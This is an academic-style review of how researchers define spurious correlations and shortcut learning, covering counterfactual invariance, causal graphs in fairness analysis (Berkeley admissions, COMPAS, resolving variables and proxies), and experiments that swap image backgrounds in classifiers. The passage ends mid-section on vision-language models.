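Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing models. A tester changes "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and checks that the predicted sentiment stays the same. Let $Z$ be the information that should not matter, here the cuisine, and let $X(z)$ be the text that would have existed had $Z$ been $z$. Write $f$ for the rule by which a model turns a text into a prediction. Counterfactual invariance to $Z$ means that any two values $z_1$ and $z_2$ lead to the same prediction:

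$$
f(X(z_1)) = f(X(z_2))
$$

In words, the output stays the same when $Z$ changes and everything that does not depend on $Z$ stays fixed. Somebody must choose $Z$ before the definition applies. Veitch and colleagues informally describe a spurious correlation as dependence on something "that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter".

It can also be hard to say what $X(z)$ would be. Feder and colleagues give the example of rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" should become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the writer's country influences only the spelling or also the subject.

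Since datasets rarely contain both versions of a text, Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. These signs depend on the direction of causation. A reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a text to explain it, so the label causes the text. In this case, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of $Z$ among reviews with the same rating. Helpfulness votes come from people who have read the review, so the text causes the label. If a confounder links $Z$ to the votes, the output must be independent of $Z$ across all reviews.

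A correlation can also come from selection, meaning how examples got into the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then predict a high rating in this dataset, even if it doesn't among films in general. Selection can require a different penalty from confounding.

Veitch and colleagues planted a cue in Amazon clothing reviews by altering the words "the" and "a" in a way that correlated with the rating. They then trained models with a penalty for violating one of the two independence conditions. With the condition that matched the causal direction, swapping the planted cue changed as few as 1.4% of predictions. With the other condition, the lowest share was 2.8%, and achieving it reduced accuracy. On unaltered reviews, the penalty for the mismatched condition could make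 a model more sensitive to the cue than no penalty.

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows with a small example that passing such a test does not establish invariance. A cue is either 0 or 1, and an output copies the cue if a hidden coin lands heads and reverses it if tails. The output is 1 half the time whatever the cue is, so the data show no dependence, but changing the cue would change the output in every case. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often an output would stay the same if the cue changed. A developer who can edit a model's inputs can check directly whether the output changes, but still has to know what else in the input a change in the cue would have affected.

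Their other main result is that full invariance is often unattainable. For almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only inputs that $Z$ does not influence. If $Z$ influences every input, as some researchers believe sex or race does, the only invariant predictor gives everyone the same answer.

Requiring invariance can also discard good evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the detail that came from enthusiasm, even if that detail makes reviews more helpful in every setting. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor is therefore not always the best choice for an unknown setting. They leave which dependencies are spurious to "problem-specific judgement".

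### Pizza, sushi and "not"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares these two definitions using an invented grammar for restaurant reviews. Every review names a food and then says something about it, as in "the pizza turned out to be crispy and delicious". The verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. But a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1 controls how often each food appears with each sentiment:

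| Review | Probability | If α = 0.6 | If α = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With $\alpha = 0.6$, half of all reviews are about pizza and 80% of those are positive, so "pizza" predicts positive sentiment. But swapping one food for the other never changes a review's label. For example, "the pizza was amazing" is still positive when edited to "the sushi was amazing". In the notation of interventions, $P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza})$ is 0.8 and $P(\text{positive} \mid do(\text{pizza}))$ is 0.5. If the model is then deployed in a city where people prefer sushi, with $\alpha = -0.6$, a predictor that relies on the food is right only 20% of the time, while one that uses the verb phrase and the adjective does as well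 as before.

The label is thus counterfactually invariant to the food, yet the food is informative about the label. Conversely, a word can affect the label without being informative about it by itself. Suppose reviews end in one of four equally common ways. "Was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" are positive, while "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are negative. "Wasn't" appears in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, and so does "delicious". No word predicts the sentiment by itself, so this dataset passes the test of Gardner and colleagues. But switching between "was" and "wasn't" always reverses the sentiment, so even a perfect reader has to use the negation.

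Real reviews are less balanced. Suppose 90% of positive reviews use "was delicious" and the rest "wasn't disappointing", while 80% of negative reviews use "was disappointing" and the rest "wasn't delicious". A review containing "delicious" is then positive 82% of the time, so the word is about as informative as "pizza" was. Gardner and colleagues would call both correlations spurious. An intervention distinguishes them, because replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment and replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't.

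Eisenstein recommends that researchers concentrate on cues that both predict the label in the data and could be changed without changing the label. This includes "pizza" and excludes "delicious". However, it also excludes "not", which researchers have complained about for years because it makes models guess "contradiction" in sentence-pair tasks. Neither definition distinguishes a negation from an adjective, and Eisenstein says that objecting only to the negation needs further justification.

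### Irrelevant cues and necessary ones

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that researchers have used "spurious" for two different problems. Changing a director's name in a film review does not normally affect the review's sentiment, so a model should ignore the name. But a reader who can't see whether a sentence contains "not" may be unable to tell whether it contradicts another sentence, so a model should use "not" in combination with other words rather than rely on it alone.

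They measure the difference with two probabilities from causal theory. Take an example with label $y$ that contains a certain cue, and call the rest of the text $t$. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the cue were something else:

$$
PN = P\big(Y_{\text{swap}} \neq y \mid \text{cue present},\ \text{rest } t,\ \text{label } y\big)
$$

Here $Y_{\text{swap}}$ is the label the example would have had with a different word in place of the cue, drawn at random from the words that fit. The probability of sufficiency starts from an example that has neither the cue nor the label, and is the chance that putting the cue in would produce the label:

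$$
PS = P\big(Y_{\text{add}} = y \mid \text{cue absent},\ \text{rest } t,\ \text{label not } y\big)
$$

$Y_{\text{add}}$ is the label the example would have had if it had contained the cue. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both depend on the context. For example, "not" does not create the contradiction between "The woman was happy" and "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'", and "Titanic" does affect the sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues therefore average both probabilities over contexts. An irrelevant cue has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, while a necessary but insufficient cue has a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency.

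Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a cue as $1 - PS$, where $PS$ is the probability of sufficiency. Taken literally, this has the same drawback as the definition of Gardner and colleagues, because hardly any word is sufficient in every context. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest that in practice a high $PS$ should be enough to treat a cue as not spurious. The probability of necessity is more useful, since it indicates whether a model should ignore a cue or learn to combine it with others.

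Their experiments used MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. As an irrelevant cue, they added two exclamation marks to the end of a quarter of the examples and arranged for 90% of these to have the label "neutral". They counted negation words and word overlap as necessary cues. Word overlap is the share of words in the second sentence that also appear in the first, and models tend to predict that the second sentence follows when overlap is high. Overlap is necessary in many cases because changing a shared word usually changes the answer. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor".

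One way to measure how much a model relies on word overlap is to test it on pairs with high overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, got 56.2% of such pairs right in HANS, a test set built to expose this shortcut, and 93.6% of similar pairs in MNLI itself. The smaller BERT-base got 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS sentences often use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors probably reflect a weak grasp of grammar rather than reliance on overlap. An irrelevant cue is easier to test because the tester can change it without changing anything else. With a necessary cue, the tester has to change other words to get a different label, so the result also depends on those words.

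A common remedy is to balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues trained models on balanced examples with the cue and tested them on examples without it, and vice versa. The choice of training group made little difference for exclamation marks but a large difference for overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. Judging those pairs may require knowledge of the world, for instance that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place.

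They also tried to erase each cue from the model's internal representation of the text, by repeatedly removing whatever a simple classifier could use to detect it. Erasing the punctuation did not change accuracy significantly. After about 300 rounds had largely erased word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. Removing the cue therefore made the model worse on the pairs where it should have helped most, since the shortcut fails on them.

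Another experiment used strings of ten numbers instead of sentences. In one version of the task, the number 2 reversed the correct answer, much as "not" does in a sentence; in the other, the 2 was irrelevant. When the researchers weakened the correlation between the 2 and the answer, the irrelevant 2 became harder to detect inside the trained networks, but the reversing 2 stayed easy to detect even when there was no correlation. Finding a cue inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it as a shortcut.

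Veitch and colleagues had tested their method on negation in MNLI, treating it as a cue that should not affect the prediction. They reasoned that annotators were given a label and then wrote a sentence to fit it, so the word "not" partly reflects a habit of writing contradictions as negations. A moderate penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-affected combination of label and negation, while slightly reducing overall accuracy. With too strong a penalty, the model gave the same answer to every pair. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that a model should rely less on "not" without ignoring it.

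### Do causal relations survive a change of setting?

The best argument for the causal criterion is that causal relations tend to hold in new settings. Many researchers assume that the world consists of separate mechanisms and that a change of setting affects only a few of them. Eisenstein suggests that in language, frequencies change more readily than meanings. For example, a town that dislikes pizza is much easier to imagine than one where "delicious" is an insult.

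Veitch and colleagues formalize this argument. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in every setting with the same causal graph and mix of labels. Their experiments support this. In one training set, 30% of the positive product reviews counted as helpful. An ordinary model trained on it did worse than chance on data where the figure was 80%. Models trained with the right penalty did better on that data but lost a little accuracy on data like the training set.

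In that experiment, the researchers changed the correlation on purpose. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) looks at natural changes in 16 tasks, such as predicting unemployment, hospital readmission or diabetes. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to pick the inputs that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking, but not high blood pressure, which they classed as a consequence of the disease. They trained some models on only the causal inputs and others on all the inputs, then tested them on a different group of people.

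In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were more accurate than those that used only causal inputs, both on people like those in the training data and on the new group. Their accuracy also fell no more than the causal models' did between the two groups. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs helped too. Some of the causal sets were very small, with five of 7,491 inputs for predicting how long patients stay in intensive care, so those models may have had too little information. But a broader selection, with 1,445 inputs in that task, did not beat the full set either.

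Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory. The theory guarantees good worst-case performance when the inputs may change by any amount, provided the data include every direct cause. Real datasets omit causes, and most real changes are milder than a reversal from $\alpha = 0.6$ to $\alpha = -0.6$. In their simulations, causal inputs were the best choice only after a strong shift. How useful the causal criterion is in practice therefore depends on how drastic a change one expects.

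*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounders. If an unmeasured variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, and its distribution differs between settings, even the relation between the causal inputs and the outcome can appear to change. A non-causal cue that carries information about the hidden variable can then make predictions more reliable. In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input in every setting, but a model trained on the pooled data learned a negative relation. Adding a stand-in for the hidden variable improved the model's predictions in new settings.

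A confounded correlation may be stable, like the one between moonlight and the tides. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that in medicine, if a common cause acts on both the cue and the disease through fixed biological mechanisms, a model that uses the cue may work just as well for a different population. Someone who rejects spurious cues because they are unreliable has no reason to reject such a cue.

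The causal criterion also needs a causal graph, which researchers can seldom infer from data alone. Nastl and Hardt tried algorithms that infer causes from data, but these either failed to run or chose inputs that did no better than the researchers' own selection. Even the direction of causation can be debatable. Eisenstein points out that the label causes the text if a reviewer had the sentiment in mind before writing, but the text causes the label if an annotator read the text and then chose the label. The words and labels could be identical in both cases, yet the method of Veitch and colleagues can require a different penalty for each case. People who agree that only causal cues should count can therefore still disagree about how to train the model.

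### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, say that the field still lacks a unified definition of a shortcut, and offer one that compares two cues and needs no causal graph. They call a cue a core feature if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share the correct label. For each cue, they take pairs of inputs that differ in that cue but agree in the other, and measure how far the model wrongly treats them as different. The cue with the stronger wrong influence is a shortcut relative to the other. They prove that if a core feature exists and the model is neither always right nor always wrong, there is also a shortcut relative to the core feature. This makes the term very broad, since almost any error then implies a shortcut.

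*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) also avoids causal graphs. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part is whatever adds information about the answer during training but not during use. Applying this definition requires knowing the conditions in which people will use the model. The definition also doesn't cover Eisenstein's example, in which the verb phrase and the adjective already determine the sentiment. "Pizza" therefore adds no information even in training, though a model may still learn to rely on it.

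Researchers who study AI agents have mostly kept the causal definition. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running code. The factual questions came with a formatting marker, and when the researchers attached the marker to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. The paper calls such a cue spurious because it correlates with the right tool but has no causal relation to the task. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) applies the same idea to the memories that agents retrieve, and counts an association as spurious if no arrow in the causal graph corresponds to it. Neither definition provides a way to find out which causal relations hold.

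Other recent methods let people decide which cues are spurious. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) looks for suspicious patterns in how further training has changed a model's weights, and advises users to inspect them and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, extend invariance to the free-form answers of language models. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. This information matters to a good answer for some requests, so they used a policy developed with domain experts to label whether it was relevant in each pair. They then trained the model to answer consistently only on the pairs where it was labelled irrelevant.

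Eisenstein had reached a similar conclusion from the pizza example. Nobody can write down a complete causal model of a language, but people often know part of one. For example, they know that actors' names do not determine whether a film review is favourable. That knowledge comes from understanding films and reviews, and Eisenstein argues that without such knowledge there is "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness".

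## Causal graphs and the choice of permitted paths to a decision

Two observers can agree on what causes what and still disagree about which causes a model may take into account when it makes decisions about people. Making the decision invariant to every protected attribute, such as race or sex, would avoid this choice, but Fawkes and Evans showed that it can produce a model that gives everyone the same answer. Researchers who use causal graphs to study discrimination therefore usually permit part of the attribute's influence, which requires someone to decide which part.

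### Admissions at Berkeley

In the 1970s, researchers examined graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for signs of sex discrimination. The university had accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. But as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), the gap vanished within departments, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Invented figures for two departments, each of which accepts men and women at the same rate, show how this can happen:

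| | Men applying | Men accepted | Women applying | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department that accepts 60% | 600 | 360 | 375 | 225 |
| Department that accepts 20% | 400 | 80 | 625 | 125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 (44%) | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |

The causal graph for this case has an arrow from sex to choice of department and another from department to admission. It may also have an arrow straight from sex to admission. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, treats this direct arrow as intentional discrimination. A hypothetical test of the direct arrow alone would send every applicant to the same department and then switch the sex on their forms. With the invented figures, the switch would not affect admissions.

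That clears the university only if the route through the department is acceptable. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, calls it "a strong normative statement" to count only the direct effect as discrimination, since hostility may keep women from applying to a department. Someone who thinks this happened at Berkeley can accept the graph and every number in the table and still conclude that the university discriminated.

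### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) introduced two labels for variables that a protected attribute influences. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy, such as an applicant's name, carries information about the attribute and, in people's judgment, should not affect the decision.

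Each label, "resolving variable" or "proxy", comes with a default for paths through unlabeled variables. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every path of arrows from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. A decision with a suspect path exhibits unresolved discrimination. Under the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy.

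Suppose an employer must not discriminate by country of origin, which influences applicants' language skills, names and hobbies. A skeptic might label language skills as resolving, because the job requires them, and would then have to exclude names and hobbies. Someone with the benevolent viewpoint might label names as a proxy and could then use language skills and hobbies. Both allow language skills and exclude names, but they differ on hobbies because neither has considered them. With hundreds of inputs, most of them unexamined, the default for unlabeled inputs could matter more than the labels.

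Since the labels apply to variables, they can't be used to call one path through a variable fair and another unfair. A woman might choose a department because the subject interests her or because she has heard that another department is hostile to women. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, as other researchers have proposed, but they consider this tedious in practice.

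### Why data alone cannot settle the question

A criterion is observational if one can calculate it from how often each combination of attribute, features, outcome and prediction occurs. One such criterion requires the model to accept the same share of men and women. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no observational criterion can determine in every case whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when people have agreed on the resolving variables.

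Their proof describes two worlds that produce identical data. In both, each person has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, a good or bad outcome, and an attribute $A$ that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. People have agreed that $X_1$ is a resolving variable.

In the first world, the attribute $A$ influences $X_1$, and $X_1$, which could be a qualification, alone determines the chance of a good outcome. The best predictor uses only $X_1$, so all of $A$'s influence on the prediction passes through the accepted variable. In the second world, $A$ influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences $X_2$, and $X_1$ is the sum of $A$ and $X_2$. The best predictor combines $A$ with $X_2$, so $A$ influences the prediction by routes that bypass $X_1$.

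But since $A + X_2$ equals $X_1$, the two predictors give the same score to anyone with the same features. Under the equations in the proof, a person whose $X_1$ is 1 has an 88% chance of a good outcome in either world, whatever their $A$, and all the other frequencies match too. Any test that uses only the data must therefore give the same result in both worlds, although only the second predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim make the same point in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) and add that even unlimited data would not help.

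The word "generally" in the theorem matters, since the two worlds match only because the numbers in the second one balance exactly. In that world, the attribute directly affects the outcome but doesn't help predict it once $X_1$ is known. If a researcher assumes that no such coincidences occur, data can rule out many graphs and sometimes leave only one. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that exact balance is not a rare accident in this field, because people who design fair predictors create it on purpose.

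### Cancelling a proxy's influence

They do so themselves to remove the influence of a proxy. Suppose a lender scores applicants using a rating of their neighbourhood, $P$, and their savings, $X$. Race, $A$, influences where people live, and it also influences their savings in other ways, for instance through discrimination in pay. The neighbourhood affects savings too, say through rents. If all the effects are linear, the model is:

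$$
X = \alpha_X A + \beta P + N_X, \qquad R = \lambda_P P + \lambda_X X
$$

Here $R$ is the lender's score, $\beta$ is the effect of the neighbourhood on savings, $\alpha_X$ is the effect of race on savings by other routes, and $N_X$ stands for everything else that affects savings. The lender chooses the weights $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_X$.

Suppose the lender has labelled the neighbourhood a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any two values $p$ and $p'$ leads to the same distribution of scores. With $\Pr$ for probability, the condition is:

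$$
\Pr(R \mid do(P = p)) = \Pr(R \mid do(P = p'))
$$

To find weights that meet it, substitute the equation for $X$ into the one for $R$:

$$
R = (\lambda_P + \lambda_X \beta)\,P + \lambda_X(\alpha_X A + N_X)
$$

The neighbourhood has no influence if the first bracket is zero, so $\lambda_P$ must equal $-\lambda_X \beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the lender gives savings a weight of 2, the neighbourhood needs a weight of −1. Moving someone to a neighbourhood with a rating 4 points higher would then raise their savings by 2 points, which would add 4 to the score, and the negative weight would subtract 4.

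Deleting the neighbourhood from the inputs would leave a score of $2X$, which would still rise by 1 for each point of neighbourhood rating. Leaving out a proxy removes its influence on a model's output only if the proxy doesn't influence any of the other inputs.

The lender also needs the right value of $\beta$, and can't get it by simply comparing savings across neighbourhoods, because race influences both savings and neighbourhood. Suppose this comparison gave 0.65 instead of the correct 0.5. The lender would set $\lambda_P$ to −1.3, and the score would fall by 0.3 for each point of neighbourhood rating. The method also requires separating the proxy's contribution from everything else, which is easy in a linear model but can be impossible in a more complicated one. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

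Now suppose the lender takes the skeptic viewpoint and accepts the neighbourhood as a resolving variable. The graph and the data stay the same, but the effect of the neighbourhood on savings is now permitted, and the lender has to remove the effect of race on savings by other routes. If the model has no access to race, the obvious way to do this is to ignore savings altogether, which also discards the permitted part. If the model receives race as an input, the lender can give race a weight of $-\lambda_X\alpha_X$, which is −0.6 when $\alpha_X$ is 0.3 and $\lambda_X$ is 2. A rule against using race as an input would therefore prevent this correction.

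The equations don't show whether the neighbourhood is a proxy or a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues write that a proxy is at first "nothing more than" a variable downstream of the attribute that people choose to label as a proxy. A variable is resolving because people accept it, and their list of accepted variables is an input to the mathematics. The Berkeley example depends on the same choice. If department choice is treated as resolving, the invented admission figures show no discrimination, but if it is treated as a proxy, the university has to accept the same share of applicants in every department, however many apply for each place.

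In the later thesis, Kilbertus assigns the labelling to "modelers and stakeholder" but offers no procedure for when they disagree. The survey about COMPAS, the program that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending, suggests that they would often disagree.

### Business necessity as a list of paths

Plečko and Bareinboim take their list of permitted paths from business necessity, the defence in American discrimination law that a practice's relevance to the job or business justifies its unequal effects. To keep the list short, they group all the ways a protected attribute can be related to a decision into three pathways. The direct pathway is the arrow from the attribute to the decision. The indirect pathway runs through variables that the attribute influences, such as education. The third pathway consists of associations through variables like age, which may differ between racial groups although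 race does not cause it. They call this pathway "spurious", meaning non-causal, but a court may still permit it.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) describes a procedure for checking a model. The user first marks each pathway as permitted or forbidden. Along a forbidden pathway, the attribute must have no effect on the prediction. Along a permitted one, its effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome. This second requirement is stricter than that of Kilbertus and colleagues, who place no limit on how strongly an attribute may act through a resolving variable. If education accounts for a gap of 5 percentage points in job success rates, it may account for a gap of 5 points in the predictions, but not 15.

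This rule clarifies a dispute between two popular statistical definitions of fairness. Statistical parity requires predictions to be unrelated to the attribute. Predictive parity requires people with the same prediction to have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. A model can satisfy both only if the outcome is unrelated to the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim show that forbidding every pathway leads to statistical parity and permitting every pathway leads to predictive parity, while permitting only some pathways leads to requirements between the two. People who argue about the two definitions may therefore disagree about which pathways are acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim leave that question to "societal consensus and legal requirements".

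They tried the procedure on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, imagining a court that permitted differences due to age and sex but didn't allow race to affect predictions directly or through criminal record and current charge. They estimated that being non-white raised the share of defendants predicted to reoffend by 6 percentage points directly and by 7.7 points indirectly. COMPAS failed because the court's rules required both effects to be zero. The direct effect of race on actual reoffending was close to zero, so its direct effect on the predictions would have been too large even if the court had permitted it.

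A list of permitted pathways doesn't settle whether the cut-off that turns a model's probabilities into yes-or-no decisions may widen the gap between groups. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male ones. It trains a model to predict hiring from sex alone, and the model correctly estimates the probabilities as 0.49 and 0.51. If the company then hires everyone with a probability of at least 0.5, it hires every man and no woman. The cut-off has widened the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

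They therefore distinguish two versions of business necessity. The strong version lets a permitted pathway contribute to the gap through both the probabilities and the cut-off, while the weak version lets it contribute only through the probabilities. Suppose 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have a doctorate, and the estimated probability of success is 0.6 with a doctorate and 0.1 without. The average probability is then 0.45 for men and 0.35 for women, a gap of 10 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires all the applicants with doctorates and no one else, so the gap becomes 20 points. If the law permits the use of doctorates, the strong version allows all 20 points and the weak version allows only 10.

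In the same paper, Plečko and Bareinboim return to Broward County with a different imaginary court, which permits the pathway through criminal record. They find nothing worrying in how race affects the company's risk scores along that pathway. But the cut-off increases the gap, and the court has not ruled on cut-offs, so the investigators prepare to argue the point at the next hearing. The framework's main practical value is probably that it can show a court which questions it still has to answer itself.

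### Whether department choice is an effect of sex

All these methods assume that people can first agree on a graph and then argue about which paths to permit. Lily Hu, who works on philosophy and applied mathematics, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, reject the first step. They argue that many things researchers draw as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

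They challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, so that one can change it without changing the others. Without modularity, it makes no sense to fix an applicant's department and then vary their sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first apply the argument to religion. Suppose a graph shows Catholicism as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing in the resurrection of Christ. By modularity, one could replace Sunday Mass with a Saturday synagogue service for all Catholics without changing Catholicism or its other effects. But attending Mass and believing in the resurrection partly make up Catholicism, as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If one removes a hydrogen atom, what remains is no longer water, so it makes little sense to ask how the water now behaves.

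They say the same about sex. In our society, more men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. Math is, in their phrase, "a male-y thing", and this is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. When we ask how a university would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied to study mathematics, we are asking about a society in which being a woman means something different. The answer may not tell us whether the university discriminates in our society.

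Their argument for this view starts from why sex discrimination matters. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is acting irrationally and perhaps unfairly, but this isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law was written for, because earlobes have no social significance. It would become that kind of wrong if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. So the direct effect of sex on admission is especially objectionable because of the wider pattern that the graph shows as indirect effects. An analyst who removes those effects to isolate the direct one also removes what makes the direct effect especially objectionable.

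If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a graph of the Berkeley case already contains a normative view before anyone labels a variable. It shows sex as a trait that people have on their own and department choice as something separate, which makes it natural to ask whether the choice excuses the admissions gap. They do not conclude that every decision that takes department into account is wrongful. They say that judging whether one is requires a moral theory and a different kind of diagram, which would show the social facts that make up a category. But they offer no test for which facts belong in that diagram, and people could disagree about that as much as they disagree about resolving variables.

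The earlobe example strongly supports the claim that sex discrimination presupposes some social pattern, but it doesn't show that each part of the pattern is essential. If one university persuaded more women to apply for mathematics, being a woman would mean much the same as before, and a causal graph could predict the effect on that university's admissions reasonably well. The objection is stronger against thought experiments that equalize everything at once, such as asking how employers would treat black applicants if black and white families had always had the same wealth.

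### Changing a name instead of a race

Kilbertus and colleagues had anticipated part of the difficulty. They separate the attribute from its proxies because it is unclear what it would mean to change a person's race or sex, whereas a proxy such as the name on a form is easy to change. Kilbertus's thesis gives the example of a pregnant woman whose job application fails. To ask what would have happened had she been a man, one has to decide whether he was born male or only seemed male to the recruiter, and whether he would be pregnant. Researchers have done the easier experiment of changing the name on the application, and found that recruiters called back applicants with typically white-sounding names considerably more often than those with African-American-sounding names.

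The condition for avoiding proxy discrimination refers only to changes in the proxy, so it doesn't require anyone to imagine a change of race. This answers the objection for proxy discrimination but not for unresolved discrimination, which still depends on tracing paths from the attribute itself. Considering only changes in the proxy also narrows the question because, as Kilbertus notes, swapping names on a form does not account for discrimination that applicants suffered before they filled it in.

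Kilbertus also defends using causal graphs for socially constructed things in general. Economists estimate how the health of a country's institutions affects its national income, although neither is a physical object, and this works as long as people agree well enough on what the terms refer to. But Kilbertus concedes that whether the terms for race and gender are stable enough is "a serious concern".

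An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) considers whether permitting some paths and forbidding others could answer an earlier version of Kohler-Hausmann's argument. If race shapes a person's schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by the police, a graph can at least include those paths and mark them as unfair, instead of treating race as skin colour alone. The essay finds this an improvement but not a full answer, because Kohler-Hausmann's argument challenged the nodes and arrows themselves.

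In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2021) defends causal tests with a distinction similar to the one between attributes and proxies. Weinberger argues that many experiments on discrimination were meant to change only a signal by which race influences a decision, such as a name, and not anyone's race. Changing such a signal is an ordinary intervention. But Weinberger adds that whether something counts as a signal of race depends on sociological and normative questions about discrimination as well as causal ones. For instance, a lender may be able to infer a great deal about race from a postcode in a segregated city and almost nothing in another. Even in the segregated city, people could disagree about whether a lender who responds to the postcode is responding to race or to house prices.

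## Experiments that remove contextual cues from classifiers

People who cannot agree on a causal graph might try to settle the matter by experiment. A researcher can delete a contextual cue, such as an image background, or replace it with a misleading one, and count how many of a classifier's answers change. These experiments have measured the effect of losing a cue quite precisely, but whether the results look good or bad depends on which examples the researcher tests.

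### Objects on the wrong background

For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, including dogs, insects, fish and vehicles. They then made several versions of each photograph, some with only the background and others with the object pasted onto the background of a different photograph.

Networks trained only on backgrounds classified 40–50% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. To see whether backgrounds could also mislead, Xiao and colleagues compared objects pasted onto a background from their own class with objects pasted onto a random one. Both sets had the rough edges that pasting leaves, so the edges could not explain a difference. With random backgrounds, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell from 89.9% to 75.6% if it had trained on the nine classes only, and from 82.3%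 to 76.3% if it had trained on all of ImageNet. Carefully chosen backgrounds misled the network more often than random ones, and for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made it name the background's class instead of the object's.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on pictures of objects with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network on such pictures, but less accurate on the original photographs. A classifier may also need the background when an object is blurred, so Xiao and colleagues call reliance on backgrounds "a nuanced question".

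### Newer vision models

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks were less easily misled by backgrounds, which suggested that general progress might solve the problem. This is only partly true for newer models. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models that match images with captions. One test used images of a city or country car on a city or country background, next to a second object such as a traffic light or a cow. They scored each model on the one of the eight combinations it handled worst.

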